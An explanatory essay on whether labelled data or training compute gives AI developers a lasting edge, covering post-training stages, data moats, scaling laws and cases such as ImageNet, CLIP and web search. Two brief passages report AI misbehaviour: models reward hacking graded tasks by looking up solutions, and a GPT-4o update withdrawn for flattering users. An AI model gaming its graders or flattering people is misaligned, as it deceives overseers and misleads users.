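# Whether Labelled Data or Model Training Gives AI Developers a Lasting Advantage

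## Labelled data, model training and dataset maintenance

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers set through training. They repeatedly run examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the output they wanted, and adjust the parameters to reduce the difference.

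Labelled data and model training are both expensive. Labelled data consists of examples that carry a judgement about what is right or better. Model training takes computing power (compute), engineers, and a good deal of research into what works. A leading company usually has plenty of both, so the question is which is harder for a rival to match, and for how long. The answer depends largely on what "labelled data" means, because the phrase now covers several quite different things.

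### What counts as a label

The oldest and simplest kind of label is a tag, such as "cat", that a person confirms by looking at a photograph. If someone asks a chatbot why her cat has stopped eating, a vet can write a good reply, and the question and reply together make a training example. The vet can also read two replies from the model and pick the better one. Or a developer can build a working copy of a holiday-rental site, instruct the model to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat that takes cats, and write a short program that checks the result.

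In each case a person has attached a judgement to an input, and a developer can train on it. Calling the checking program a label stretches ordinary usage a little, since nobody marks individual attempts, but somebody decided beforehand what counts as success, and the program applies that decision to every attempt. Researchers already use the word for choices between answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced ChatGPT's forerunner InstructGPT, describes human comparisons as labels and the people who make them as labellers.

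The photo tag trains an image classifier, a model that only outputs such tags. The other cat examples train language models. Developers use the written reply for supervised fine-tuning, the choice between replies for preference tuning, and the rental-site task for reinforcement learning.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model goes through a huge body of text, predicting each next token (a short word or a piece of a longer one). Nobody has to label the text, because the token that actually comes next is the correct answer. Lambert, in *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training, says models usually train on 5 to more than 50 trillion tokens, and that labs gather and filter ten to twenty times more than they use. Inkling, a model with downloadable parameters that Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, trained on 45 trillion tokens of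 text, images, audio and video, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI. People do work at this stage, mostly on choosing sources, filtering them and removing repeated passages.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. In Lambert's example, a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 receives the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It continues with George W. Bush, then mentions the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A version that has gone through further training names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. The stages of this further training are together called post-training. In *What Broke & Why*, a book about running reinforcement learning on one or a few graphics chips, Verma (2026) writes that supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and reinforcement learning against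 a checking program teaches judgement.

Some developers follow a slightly different order, and many add steps. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent open model that went through 7.1 trillion tokens of pretraining, then about 100 billion tokens of "mid-training" on text heavy in science and reasoning, then supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

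**Supervised fine-tuning.** *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines this stage as training on expert demonstrations, each a prompt paired with a target response. As in pretraining, each step raises the probability that the model assigns to the next token, in this case the next token of the written answer, given the question and the answer so far. The difference is that a person wrote the text for this purpose. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to select about 40 contractors, hired through the freelance site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. The resulting dataset had about 13,000 prompts. The contractors had to write some of the prompts too, because customers at the time seldom sent the model plain instructions.

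**Learning from human preferences.** Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, and preference data takes advantage of this. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank four to nine answers to the same prompt, and collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

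The rankings then train a second model, the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, r. The developer fits it so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B equals

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 points means about an 88% chance that A wins. Once the reward model predicts human choices reasonably well, it can score answers in place of people. The main model writes answers to a new batch of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the main model close to its supervised version, so that it does not drift into text that only the reward model rates highly. Direct preference optimisation, a variant that needs less compute, skips the separate reward model and trains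 the main model on the pairs themselves.

These labels are rough. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Lambert adds that the preferred answer need not be correct, since it only has to beat the alternatives. Even so, labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier model, with 175 billion. Labellers who had produced none of the training data also favoured the InstructGPT models. On this test, which measured how well the models did what people asked more than what they knew, a modest amount of human judgement made up for a hundredfold difference in size.

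**Reinforcement learning on scored tasks.** The developer supplies a way to check the model's answer, but not the answer itself. Barber and Denain, who gathered accounts from 18 people at start-ups and AI labs for the research group Epoch AI, define a task as a prompt that sets an objective, together with a grader that decides whether, or how far, the model met it. The grader may be a set of software tests, or another model that marks the attempt against a written rubric. The reinforcement learning environment consists of the actions the model can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, and the files or simulated application those actions affect. People in the trade use "task" and "environment" loosely, and sellers often bundle them. An environment that copies a spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks, such as making a pivot table of revenue by region.

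The model tries the same task many times, and training strengthens whatever the successful attempts had in common. This works only if some attempts succeed and others fail, because otherwise there is nothing to compare. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

Before training starts, people invent the task, write the grader, sometimes have a colleague solve the task blind to prove that it is possible, and then look for loopholes. They do this because models find ways to score without doing the job, a failure known as reward hacking. One interviewee described models that looked up the solution, or inspected later versions of the software they were supposed to repair. All this preparation is why a single task usually costs hundreds or thousands of dollars.

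A firm that can write a reliable checker for a task avoids the noise of preference data. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of Mellum 2, a model from May 2026, chose checkable tasks for that reason. Every prompt in their reinforcement learning set had an unambiguous programmatic test, so they did not need a reward model. Many chatbot requests have no such test. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, uses a learned reward model for one of its reinforcement learning stages and warns that a higher score does not always mean a better response.

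One form of labelled data can also become another. A successful attempt at a graded task can serve as a written answer in supervised fine-tuning, and Barber and Denain found labs using environments this way. Models now also supply many of the preference judgements. An outsider can therefore learn little from a count of "labels owned" without knowing the labels' form and origin.

### Collecting, labelling and maintaining data

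The cost of data has at least three parts, though people often speak of it as one sum. ImageNet, the image collection that dominated computer vision in the 2010s, is a good example for distinguishing them because its builders described each step.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains that ImageNet's builders first collected pictures by typing nouns from WordNet, an electronic dictionary, and their synonyms into several image search engines. They translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian to find more pictures. The word that found each photograph served as its tentative label.

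To label the images, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw a batch of candidate pictures with a definition and marked those that fitted. Harder categories needed more votes. Five people might have to check a picture for "Burmese cat", but far fewer for "cat". An independent check found the accepted labels 99.7% precise. The annual competition built on the collection offered about 1.2 million training images. *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016) includes in the cost of a dataset both wages and the time of the researchers who decide what it should contain and of those who design the interface and the procedure.

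Maintenance is the work that keeps a dataset usable after it is created: cleaning, removing duplicates, relabelling, updating, tracking versions, and checking that the owner still has the right to use the material. In 2011, ImageNet's competition organisers replaced 321 of its 1,000 categories, dropping some, such as "New Zealand beach", that were unsuitable for the new task of locating an object in a picture. A year later they replaced 90 more with breeds of dog. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), which proposed a standard questionnaire for dataset creators, also treats maintenance separately. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), the questionnaire has separate groups of questions about how the data was acquired, how it was cleaned and labelled, and who will support, host and maintain the dataset.

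The split among the three costs depends on the kind of data. Collection and cleaning account for nearly all the cost of pretraining text. A graded task may need almost no collection, because people create both the input and the judgement.

Upkeep varies even more between types of data. A photo correctly labelled "cat" in 2010 is still correctly labelled. Written answers also stay useful fairly long. Lambert notes that they need not come from the model being trained, and Pike (2024), in *LLMs Aren't Just "Trained On the Internet" Anymore*, observes that a lab can train later models on the examples it commissions. Preference data ages faster because it works best when people have compared outputs from the current family of models, and a new family writes differently. Graded tasks become less useful as models improve, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees would discard a task once the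 model passed it about 70% of the time.

### The final training run and the research behind it

"Training" is similarly ambiguous. The cost reported in headlines is usually that of the final training run, which produced the released model. Before that run, developers also spend money on smaller trial runs, which Epoch AI says they often call "derisking runs", as well as on failed ideas, generating training data with models, and models they never release.

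Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the cost of final runs with total research and development compute spending at three companies. They estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024, of which final runs took 9.6%. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million, based on spending that the two Chinese developers had disclosed in order to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The error bars are wide, and most of the gap between MiniMax and the others disappears if its video models are excluded. But it seems safe to say that final runs were the smaller part of the spending at all three companies, and a rival who already knows which experiments worked might avoid some of the rest.

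### How the meaning shifted

In 2012 a neural network by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton beat every other entry in the ImageNet competition by a wide margin. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, credits this result with making the contest famous. That sort of model was trained only to predict each picture's label. More labelled pictures generally meant a better classifier, and people with no special training could label them cheaply.

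Language models get most of their knowledge from unlabelled text, so labels now serve mainly to steer that knowledge towards useful behaviour and extend it where the text offers little. This takes fewer examples and better-qualified people. Pike reported that by 2024 Scale AI was turning to academics with doctorates, lawyers, accountants and poets. In 2025 the emphasis moved to tasks that a program can check. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quotes, wrote that reinforcement learning on such tasks gave so much capability for the money that it absorbed compute meant for pretraining. Labs ended the year with models of roughly the same size but much longer reinforcement learning runs.

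Arguments about labelled data therefore need to specify the kind of data. Labelling cat photos could fairly be called cheap piecework, but that description fits graded office tasks poorly. Written answers are also more likely to remain useful to whoever holds them than preferences people gave on the outputs of a model that has since been retired.

Outsiders have trouble checking whether such claims hold for the leading labs. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. According to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, the summary must include the types of labels in any dataset that has them. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* mentions trillions of tokens from public sources, partners, users, human trainers and synthetic data. The law firm Goodwin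 (2026) compared it with Anthropic's filing and found that neither company names any dataset.

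## When an advantage in data lasts

A durable advantage, which investors usually call a moat, is a lead that rivals cannot remove quickly or cheaply by buying, copying or rebuilding whatever produces it. A company can own a hundred million labelled examples and still have no durable advantage if a competitor can buy similar ones next month or do as well without them.

Four questions help to tell a durable lead from a temporary one:

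1. Is the thing scarce? Few other firms should have it, or anything that does the same job.
2. Can its owner exclude others, by secrecy, contract or law?
3. Is it costly to reproduce? What counts is the cheapest route to the same result, which may look nothing like the original one.
4. Does it keep its value as the world changes and models improve?

An advantage in data has to pass all four tests to last, because failing any one gives rivals a way to catch up. For example, ImageNet's labels took years of careful work, but its builders let other researchers download them, so the labels gave no developer a lasting lead.

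The strategy scholar Jay Barney argued in 1991 that a resource protects a firm for long only if it is valuable, rare, hard to imitate and hard to substitute. *Can Big Data Protect a Firm from Competition?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2017) applies this test to consumer data and concludes that the data usually fails at least one part. Sellers can sell the same data many times, because one firm's use doesn't use it up. Target became famous for supposedly working out from purchases that a customer was pregnant, but other firms can buy lists of expecting parents from the credit agency Experian. WhatsApp grew despite competing with phone companies that had enormous records of who messaged whom, and it had 55 employees when Facebook bought it for $22 billion.

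A technology trade association paid for that work, whose examples were chosen after they had already succeeded. It also concerns data that people leave behind wherever they shop or browse. By contrast, a lawyer's written answer to a hard question exists only if someone pays for it. Labelled data should therefore be scarcer than shopping records and cost more to reproduce. It is no more exclusive, though, unless a contract stops the seller from selling it again.

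### Network effects and scale effects

In *The Empty Promise of Data Moats*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Casado and Lauten (2019) make a case against data moats to start-up founders. They think most so-called data network effects are scale effects. They define a network effect as a gain that each participant gets when others join, usually because participants deal with one another directly. A telephone that reaches five people is nearly useless, and one that reaches everybody is hard to give up. Netflix also improves as its audience grows, because more viewing histories make for better recommendations, but Casado and Lauten call this a scale effect because its viewers never deal with one another.

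A customer who leaves the telephone network loses contact with everyone on it, while one who leaves Netflix for a rival loses, as far as the data goes, some quality in the recommendations.

Ordinary scale effects can still protect a firm, since a large factory spreads its fixed costs over more goods. Casado and Lauten argue that data often works the opposite way. A newcomer first needs what they call a minimum viable corpus, the smallest collection worth training on. It can build one by crawling the web, trading a service for early users' data, reusing data from a neighbouring field or generating examples by program. Casado and Lauten mention a start-up with a handful of engineers that used generated data to beat two very large incumbents, whose decades of records did not suit the problem.

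Once a firm has collected the easy examples, each useful new one costs more because the rest are harder to find and label cleanly. Each also adds less, because it overlaps with what the firm already has. Meanwhile, the old data becomes outdated as streets and attitudes change, and a larger collection takes more work to keep current. On this account, the leader's progress slows as its collection grows, and competitors catch up.

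Their evidence is mostly experience with start-ups, plus one study by Arun Chaganty of Eloquent Labs on customers' questions to a support chatbot. Roughly the first 20% of the effort covered about 20% of what customers wanted. After that, returns diminished, data became more expensive to capture and clean, and coverage levelled off near 40%. Many of the remaining questions came up only once, so past transcripts could not contain them.

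The 40% ceiling seems to be largely a result of the technology of the time. One of the hard queries in the post comes from a customer asking about something they were expecting on their doorstep. This means the same as the easy query "Where is my package?", and a current language model would recognise that. So 40% is a poor guide to what a chatbot can cover now. It is more believable that developers collect the common cases early, and that the remaining cases are rare and expensive to collect.

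Casado and Lauten accept that data can sometimes protect a firm, such as when the data has few sources, or when those sources will deal with only one supplier, as some government buyers do. Credit bureaus and legal publishers have held their markets for decades this way. A firm can also keep competitors out by passing strict security checks, or by cleaning up messy public data, since a rival would have to repeat that work. They also accept that in some fields a little more accuracy wins the market. Hospitals would be far more likely to use a cancer screen that is 85% accurate than one that is 80% accurate, and the extra use would bring in more data.

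### What the next halving of errors costs

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), researchers at the Chinese technology company Baidu, measured how fast the returns to more data diminish for several kinds of model. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, they trained models on larger and larger slices of the same dataset, increasing the model's size along with the amount of data. For image classifiers trained on ImageNet, the error rate fell in proportion to n^−0.309, where n is the number of training examples. For speech recognition the exponent was −0.299.

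With an exponent of about −0.3, ten times as many examples multiply the error by 10^−0.3, or 0.501, which roughly halves it. Suppose a classifier gets 20% of pictures wrong after training on a million labels, and each label costs $1.

| Labels | Total cost | Error rate | Average correct answers before the first mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $1 million | 20% | 4 |
| 10 million | $10 million | 10% | 9 |
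| 100 million | $100 million | 5% | 19 |

Cutting the error from 20% to 10% costs $9 million, or $0.9 million for each percentage point. Cutting it from 10% to 5% costs $90 million, or $18 million a point. At 100 million labels, one more label reduces the error by about 1/400 as much as it did at one million. These figures assume that the price of a label stays at $1, which understates the leader's costs if Casado and Lauten are right that useful examples become harder to find.

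A firm that always has ten times as many labels as its rival might be ten percentage points more accurate when the two hold 10 million and 1 million labels, but only five points more accurate when they hold 100 million and 10 million. Its lead has halved, but at both stages it makes half as many mistakes as its rival. Whether the extra data still protects the firm depends on whether customers will pay for the last gains in accuracy.

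Small differences in accuracy probably don't matter for sorting holiday photos, but they may for long chains of work, as the last column of the table shows. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, point out that a system which succeeds with probability p completes p / (1 − p) tasks on average before its first failure. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore lengthens the average run from 99 tasks to 999. Measured this way, the leader's margin in the example grows from five tasks to ten, even though its margin in percentage points shrinks. The AI researcher Will Depue makes the stronger claim that additional data becomes more valuable as models improve.

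In *Is knowledge power?*, the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright draw the same contrast between products. They observe that a smart thermostat learns a household's habits quickly, which helps explain why Nest, the first to sell one, soon had serious competitors. By contrast, a driver-assistance system might reach 90% accuracy with a moderate amount of driving data but need vastly more to reach 99.99%, and the last few percentage points matter most because lives depend on them.

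The exponent varies a lot. In Hestness and colleagues' tests of word-by-word language models it was about −0.066, so ten times the unlabelled text lowered the prediction error by 14%. The later Chinchilla equation separates the effect of more text from that of a larger model. The error rate also can't reach zero, since some inputs are ambiguous and some labels are wrong. If 4 of the 20 points in the example could not be removed, the error rates would be 20%, 12% and 8%, and the leader's lead would shrink proportionally as well as in percentage points.

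Preference labels appear to run into diminishing returns sooner. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived and tested a formula for what they buy. The improvement over the starting model grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K}),

where M is the number of comparisons and K limits how far training may move the model from where it started. With K large enough not to bind, going from 1 million to 100 million comparisons would raise the improvement by only about 15%. That stretches the formula well past the evidence, since the largest test used 300,000 comparisons and a large model stood in for the human judges. Even so, it fitted their results closely, and much better than formulas in which the gains grow in a straight line or with the square root of M.

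More labels can also add nothing. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a family of reward models, reports that training on 12 million extra uncurated preference pairs produced a model no better than the one the developers had started from. The extra data became useful after careful filtering and correction, so part of the advantage comes from curation.

Hestness and colleagues also found that better model designs lowered the whole curve of error against dataset size without changing its slope. At an exponent of −0.3, a design that halves the error at every size has the same effect as ten times the labels, so a rival with research skill and few labels can match a leader with many.

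### Learning from customers

The firms discussed so far bought their labels. A company with a popular product can also collect data as it serves its users, and use that data to improve the product and attract more users. Hagiu and Wright call this data-enabled learning. *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) presents a formal model of when this learning keeps an entrant out.

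An incumbent and an entrant compete on price, period after period. Each product has a basic value to customers, plus an extra value f(N) that rises with N, the amount of past custom the firm has learned from. The extra value may level off, and the two firms may learn at different rates. Either can sell below cost today in order to gain data for tomorrow. The entrant wins only if the basic value of its product exceeds the incumbent's by at least

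Δ = (1 − δ) × Σ δ^j × [f_I(N_I + j) − f_E(N_E + j)], summed over j = 0, 1, 2, …

The subscripts I and E stand for incumbent and entrant. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a firm puts on the next period relative to this one. So Δ is a weighted average of the incumbent's learning advantage now and in every later period, calculated as if each firm kept winning.

An incumbent's data protects it much less against a rival with patient investors and more room to learn. Suppose the incumbent has learned all it can, which adds 10 to its product's value. The entrant starts from nothing but has a better algorithm, and gains 1 in each period until it reaches 12. With a discount factor δ of 0.95, Δ is about 1.3, so the entrant's basic product must be worth about 1.3 more than the incumbent's for the entrant to win. With more patient investors and a δ of 0.98, Δ is about −0.5, and the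 entrant wins with an identical basic product because it can afford to subsidise customers until its learning pays off.

In the model, learning can also happen either across users or within a user. Google Maps learns across users, because traffic reports from one driver improve it for all drivers. A thermostat that learns when one family goes to bed improves only for that family, so its learning is within a user. With the same learning curves, the same condition determines who wins in both cases, but the winner earns more from learning across users. Customers who expect a product to adapt to them can foresee that leaving will get harder, so they want a lower price before they commit. Learning within a user keeps existing customers from switching but doesn't help win new ones. Hagiu and Wright think the strongest positions combine both kinds of learning.

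*Echo* (2026), a paper on training AI agents from their users' corrections, argues that deployment exposes an agent to rare, company-specific requirements missing from the internet, that the agent improves and attracts more users, and that this feedback loop becomes the main barrier to entry. The loop works only if what the agent learns at one company helps at another. Learning about one firm's own codebase creates a switching cost for that firm instead. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, made a similar point about business versions of ChatGPT, which can improve as a company's employees use them without improving the general model. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), whether such loops protect AI developers for long is still an open empirical question.

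Evidence from an established business is more definite. In *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019) used Amazon's own sales records to test how data improves forecasts. They varied the number of products, N, and the number of periods for which a product had been on sale, T. Theory suggested that the relative error would shrink at the rate 1/√N + 1/√T, so both kinds of data would help, with diminishing returns. In practice, a longer history improved the forecasts, while adding products made almost no difference. Bajari was Amazon's chief economist at the time, and the finding suits a company that regulators suspect of gaining too much from its data. Still, although selling many other products gave Amazon little help in forecasting a new one, a seller with two years of sales history for a product has data that a newcomer can't collect in a month.

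A large stock of data may also lack what a particular task needs. Hagiu and Wright quote the founder of x.ai, a start-up whose software agent arranged meetings by email. Asked whether Google's calendars and mailboxes threatened the business, the founder replied that Google had no relevant data, because none of its records showed how people answer a software agent that proposes a time. The start-up had to collect that data itself by sending proposals and recording the replies.

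### Stale stock and fresh supply

Andrew Ng, who leads the start-up studio AI Fund, accepts much of the sceptics' case. He writes in *How to Build AI Startups Part 2* that data offers little protection when performance levels off. If people recognise speech with 95% accuracy, for example, a competitor can go from 90% to 91% much more easily than the leader can go from 94% to 95%. Data also offers little protection when the right answers never change, because rivals have time to collect the same examples, or when newer methods need only a small dataset.

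According to Ng, data does protect a business when more of it keeps improving performance across the range of dataset sizes that competitors can realistically reach. This happens in web search, where rare queries make up a large share of the total. Data also protects a business when the market has room for only one leader and customers switch easily, so that a ride-hailing firm with slightly faster routes takes most of the riders. Customer data can also make it hard for customers to leave, especially if they could not export it or make sense of it elsewhere.

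Staleness lowers the value of a stock of data but raises the value of a source that keeps producing it. Ng's remaining condition and Casado and Lauten's argument can therefore both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. Casado and Lauten treat staleness as a reason why data moats erode, while Ng thinks changing data makes social media companies especially hard to attack, because the topics people post about keep changing and only a firm with a constant supply can keep up. A developer that bought a million preference labels two years ago has a stock, while one whose users choose between answers every day has a source. The fourth test should be applied to whichever one the firm relies on.

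How long an advantage in data lasts also depends on what the data records. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) separates data that helps a model do a task from data that helps someone verify the result. It argues that general models will learn the standard way of doing most jobs, partly because their developers hire experts to teach them, so a company's private record of how it does those jobs will lose value. Records of which results turned out right or wrong should keep their value for longer.

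### When everyone needs less data

Tucker and colleagues think it is only partly right that data-poor firms benefit most when research steadily reduces the number of examples a model needs. They describe performance as a function f(d) of the amount of data d. An improvement in data efficiency lets a firm reach a given level of performance with less data, which they call the access effect. It also lets a firm get better performance from a given amount of data, which they call the performance effect.

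The access effect lets new firms enter the market. The performance effect benefits every firm, including the leader, which may gain more than the others. For example, a model that raises users' engagement by 5% is worth more to a company with a billion users than to one with a million. In a market where customers simply choose the best product, a method available to every firm doesn't change the ranking. Where a product is worthless below some level of performance, as with self-driving cars, the improvement may bring only the firms with the most data up to that level.

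The form of the improvement also matters. In the earlier example, the follower has 1 million labels and a 20% error rate, while the leader has 100 million labels and a 5% error rate. If a new method makes each label as useful as two, the rates fall to about 16% and 4%, and the leader still makes a quarter as many mistakes as the follower. If instead both firms receive the equivalent of 10 million extra labels, the follower's error rate falls to nearly 10% while the leader's hardly changes, so the leader makes half as many mistakes. Tucker and colleagues suggest that transfer learning, which starts from a model already trained on other data, has an effect like that of the extra labels. These figures assume that both firms have the new method or the shared model, and the gap widens if only the leader has it.

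## The argument that large firms already own the costly labels

The argument that labelled data protects the leading AI developers has five steps:

1. Good models need labelled data.
2. Labels are expensive.
3. Large firms already hold them, from past labelling projects and from the people who use their products.
4. Newcomers cannot get an equivalent.
5. So large firms keep their lead.

The conclusion needs all four premises, so a newcomer can get in if any one of them is weak. It also depends on an unlisted assumption, that better labels improve products enough that customers will notice and switch.

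### The case for each premise

Good models almost certainly need labels, since a modest amount of human judgement let the small InstructGPT model beat GPT-3. The usual objection is that language models learn nearly everything they know from unlabelled text, but that only shows that a developer needs few labels. It is a stronger objection to the idea that a huge stock of labels is worth having. A start-up could certainly afford the labelled data that InstructGPT used, but current models use a good deal more, much of it graded tasks.

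Graded tasks are the best evidence that labels are expensive. At $1,000 each, 10,000 tasks cost $10 million before any training starts. A sceptic can answer that this sum keeps out a university group but not a company with serious investors. A defender of the premise might reply that developers must keep buying tasks, because old ones stop being useful as models improve, and that a leader can pay for them from revenue. But the leader's old tasks stop being useful too, so it has to buy new ones just as the newcomer does.

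The third premise is that large firms already have the labels. Users of a popular product produce them constantly. Chatbot users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, choose between two replies, or rephrase a question after a poor answer. Programmers accept or delete suggested lines of code. The developer can turn any of these actions into training data without paying a labeller, and it also learns what people ask.

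Labels from usage are cheap, but they can train a model to behave badly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter people. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. A firm with hundreds of millions of users therefore still has to work out which of their reactions to trust, but a firm without users lacks this data altogether.

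The argument also assumes that newcomers can't get equivalent labels. The best support for this is the feedback loop between users and data, which a newcomer with no users cannot start. The main objection is that a newcomer only needs labels that do the same job as the leader's, and labelling companies will produce new ones for anyone who pays. This objection fails where only one firm can collect the data or where a firm has an exclusive licence to the source.

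### Pictures

Image classification is a good test of the argument because labels mattered so much there, and because both public and private collections exist.

ImageNet grew to more than 14 million pictures in about 22,000 categories, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk checked the pictures one by one. Its builders gave it away, so a newcomer in 2012 could start with the same ImageNet labels as Google.

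Repeating the work would not have cost much either. For *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023), researchers had US workers on Mechanical Turk relabel ImageNet's training pictures. Amazon's 20% fee came to $4,060.80, which implies about $20,300 for the workers and $24,400 in all, or roughly two cents a picture. The job was easier the second time, since about three-quarters of the pictures the workers saw already belonged to ImageNet. The total also excludes the cost of collecting the pictures and designing the procedure. Even so, no large firm could have kept rivals out for long with labels this cheap.

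Google's private collection, JFT-300M, had 300 million pictures, about 250 times as many as ImageNet's annual competition offered for training. An algorithm labelled them using signals from web pages, the links between pages and feedback from users. It started with over a billion possible pairings of picture and label and kept the most reliable. According to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), it produced 375 million labels in 18,291 classes, and about 20% were wrong. Only a company with a search engine could easily have made such a collection, so JFT-300M is a good example of a large firm holding labels that its ordinary business had produced.

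In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017), Google researchers trained models on random samples of 10 million, 30 million and 100 million of the pictures, and on all 300 million. They then trained each model further to locate objects in photographs. Performance rose with the logarithm of the number of pictures, so going from 30 million to 300 million improved it about as much as going from 10 million to 100 million. Another gain of that size would take 3 billion pictures.

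Google later collected nearly that many. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) reports results on JFT-3B, which has about 30,000 classes and which Google labelled with a semi-automatic pipeline. Switching to it improved a model of the same size, and let the researchers train larger models with less risk of overfitting, in which a model memorises its training pictures. So the private collection kept helping, though each further gain took steadily more pictures. Facebook had a similar source in Instagram, where users label their own photographs with hashtags, and its researchers also found logarithmic gains. Outsiders could look at the pictures but not scrape them for research.

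The argument is fairly strong up to this point, because two large firms had labels that nobody else could get and those labels improved their models. Its weak point turned out to be the premise that newcomers had no equivalent.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) describes CLIP, which learned from 400 million pictures and the text that accompanied them on the web. CLIP has two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a piece of text. The developers trained them on large batches of pictures and captions, adjusting both networks so that each picture's numbers came out close to those of its own caption and far from those of the other captions in the batch. To classify a new photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and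 picks the closest.

CLIP correctly classified about 76% of ImageNet's test pictures without training on any of ImageNet's labelled examples, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on all of them. CLIP still depended on human judgement because it learned from captions people had written, but OpenAI had not commissioned any of those captions. Although OpenAI kept its 400 million picture-caption pairs private, by 2022 the non-profit LAION had published links to more than 5 billion pictures with their captions.

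CLIP did poorly on some specialised tasks, including spotting tumours in images of lymph node tissue, recognising types of land in satellite pictures and counting objects. Web captions seldom record such things. Radford and colleagues also estimated that CLIP would need about 1,000 times as much compute to match the best existing systems across their tests without task-specific labels. A newcomer could therefore replace expensive labels with captions and more training for everyday pictures, but one without compute was not much better off, and one that wanted to detect tumours still needed pathologists to label images.

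### Clicks as labels in web search

Search engines provide the clearest example of labels that come from usage. When someone skips the first two results and clicks on the third, the click is a rough judgement that the third was better. Google handles about 90% of the world's searches and collects about the same share of these judgements. Other firms can't buy equivalent judgements from contractors, because much of the value lies in the enormous variety of things people search for.

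*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of Google's position this explains. The paper, first circulated in January 2025 and since revised, combines a field experiment with Microsoft's records from Bing, Google's largest rival in the United States.

From Bing's records they took 43,991 search terms that nobody had entered in the previous year and followed them for another year. Their measure of quality was the share of searches in which the user clicked the top result. A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, since people who search for a news event early on may be keener to click than people who look it up later. They therefore counted only the changes in clicks that they could predict from Bing showing a different top result. They fitted this curve:

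click rate = α + β × (n^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

Here n is the number of earlier searches for the same term, α is a starting level and β sets the size of the gain. If θ is 0, each search helps as much as the last, and if θ is 1, the gain is exactly logarithmic. They estimated θ at 0.95 and β at 0.0056, so each doubling of the data adds roughly half a percentage point. Google handles about eight times as many US desktop searches as Bing, or three doublings. With Google's data, Bing's click rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%.

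The experiment tested whether people would notice differences in search quality, using a browser extension to record the searches of 2,354 desktop users. When the researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine, 1.2% moved to Bing. When they offered another group $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58% of its Google users accepted, and a third of those stayed with Bing afterwards. For some participants, the extension reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results, which lowers quality by much more than Google's data would raise it. Bing's share in that group was only 3.4 percentage points lower, though the estimate is imprecise and could be consistent with a drop of up to 9 points.

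Allcott and colleagues then simulated giving Google's search and click data to Bing, and Google's share of US desktop search stayed at 88.9%. But Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24% if users were attentive, knew how good both products were and could switch without effort. Google does hold labels that nobody else has, but on this evidence they aren't the main reason it keeps its customers, many of whom have never tried Bing.

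Allcott and colleagues call the part about data more speculative than the rest of their work because it relies on strong assumptions and on search terms that were new to Bing. Microsoft supplied the records, three of the five authors had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had done litigation consulting for Google.

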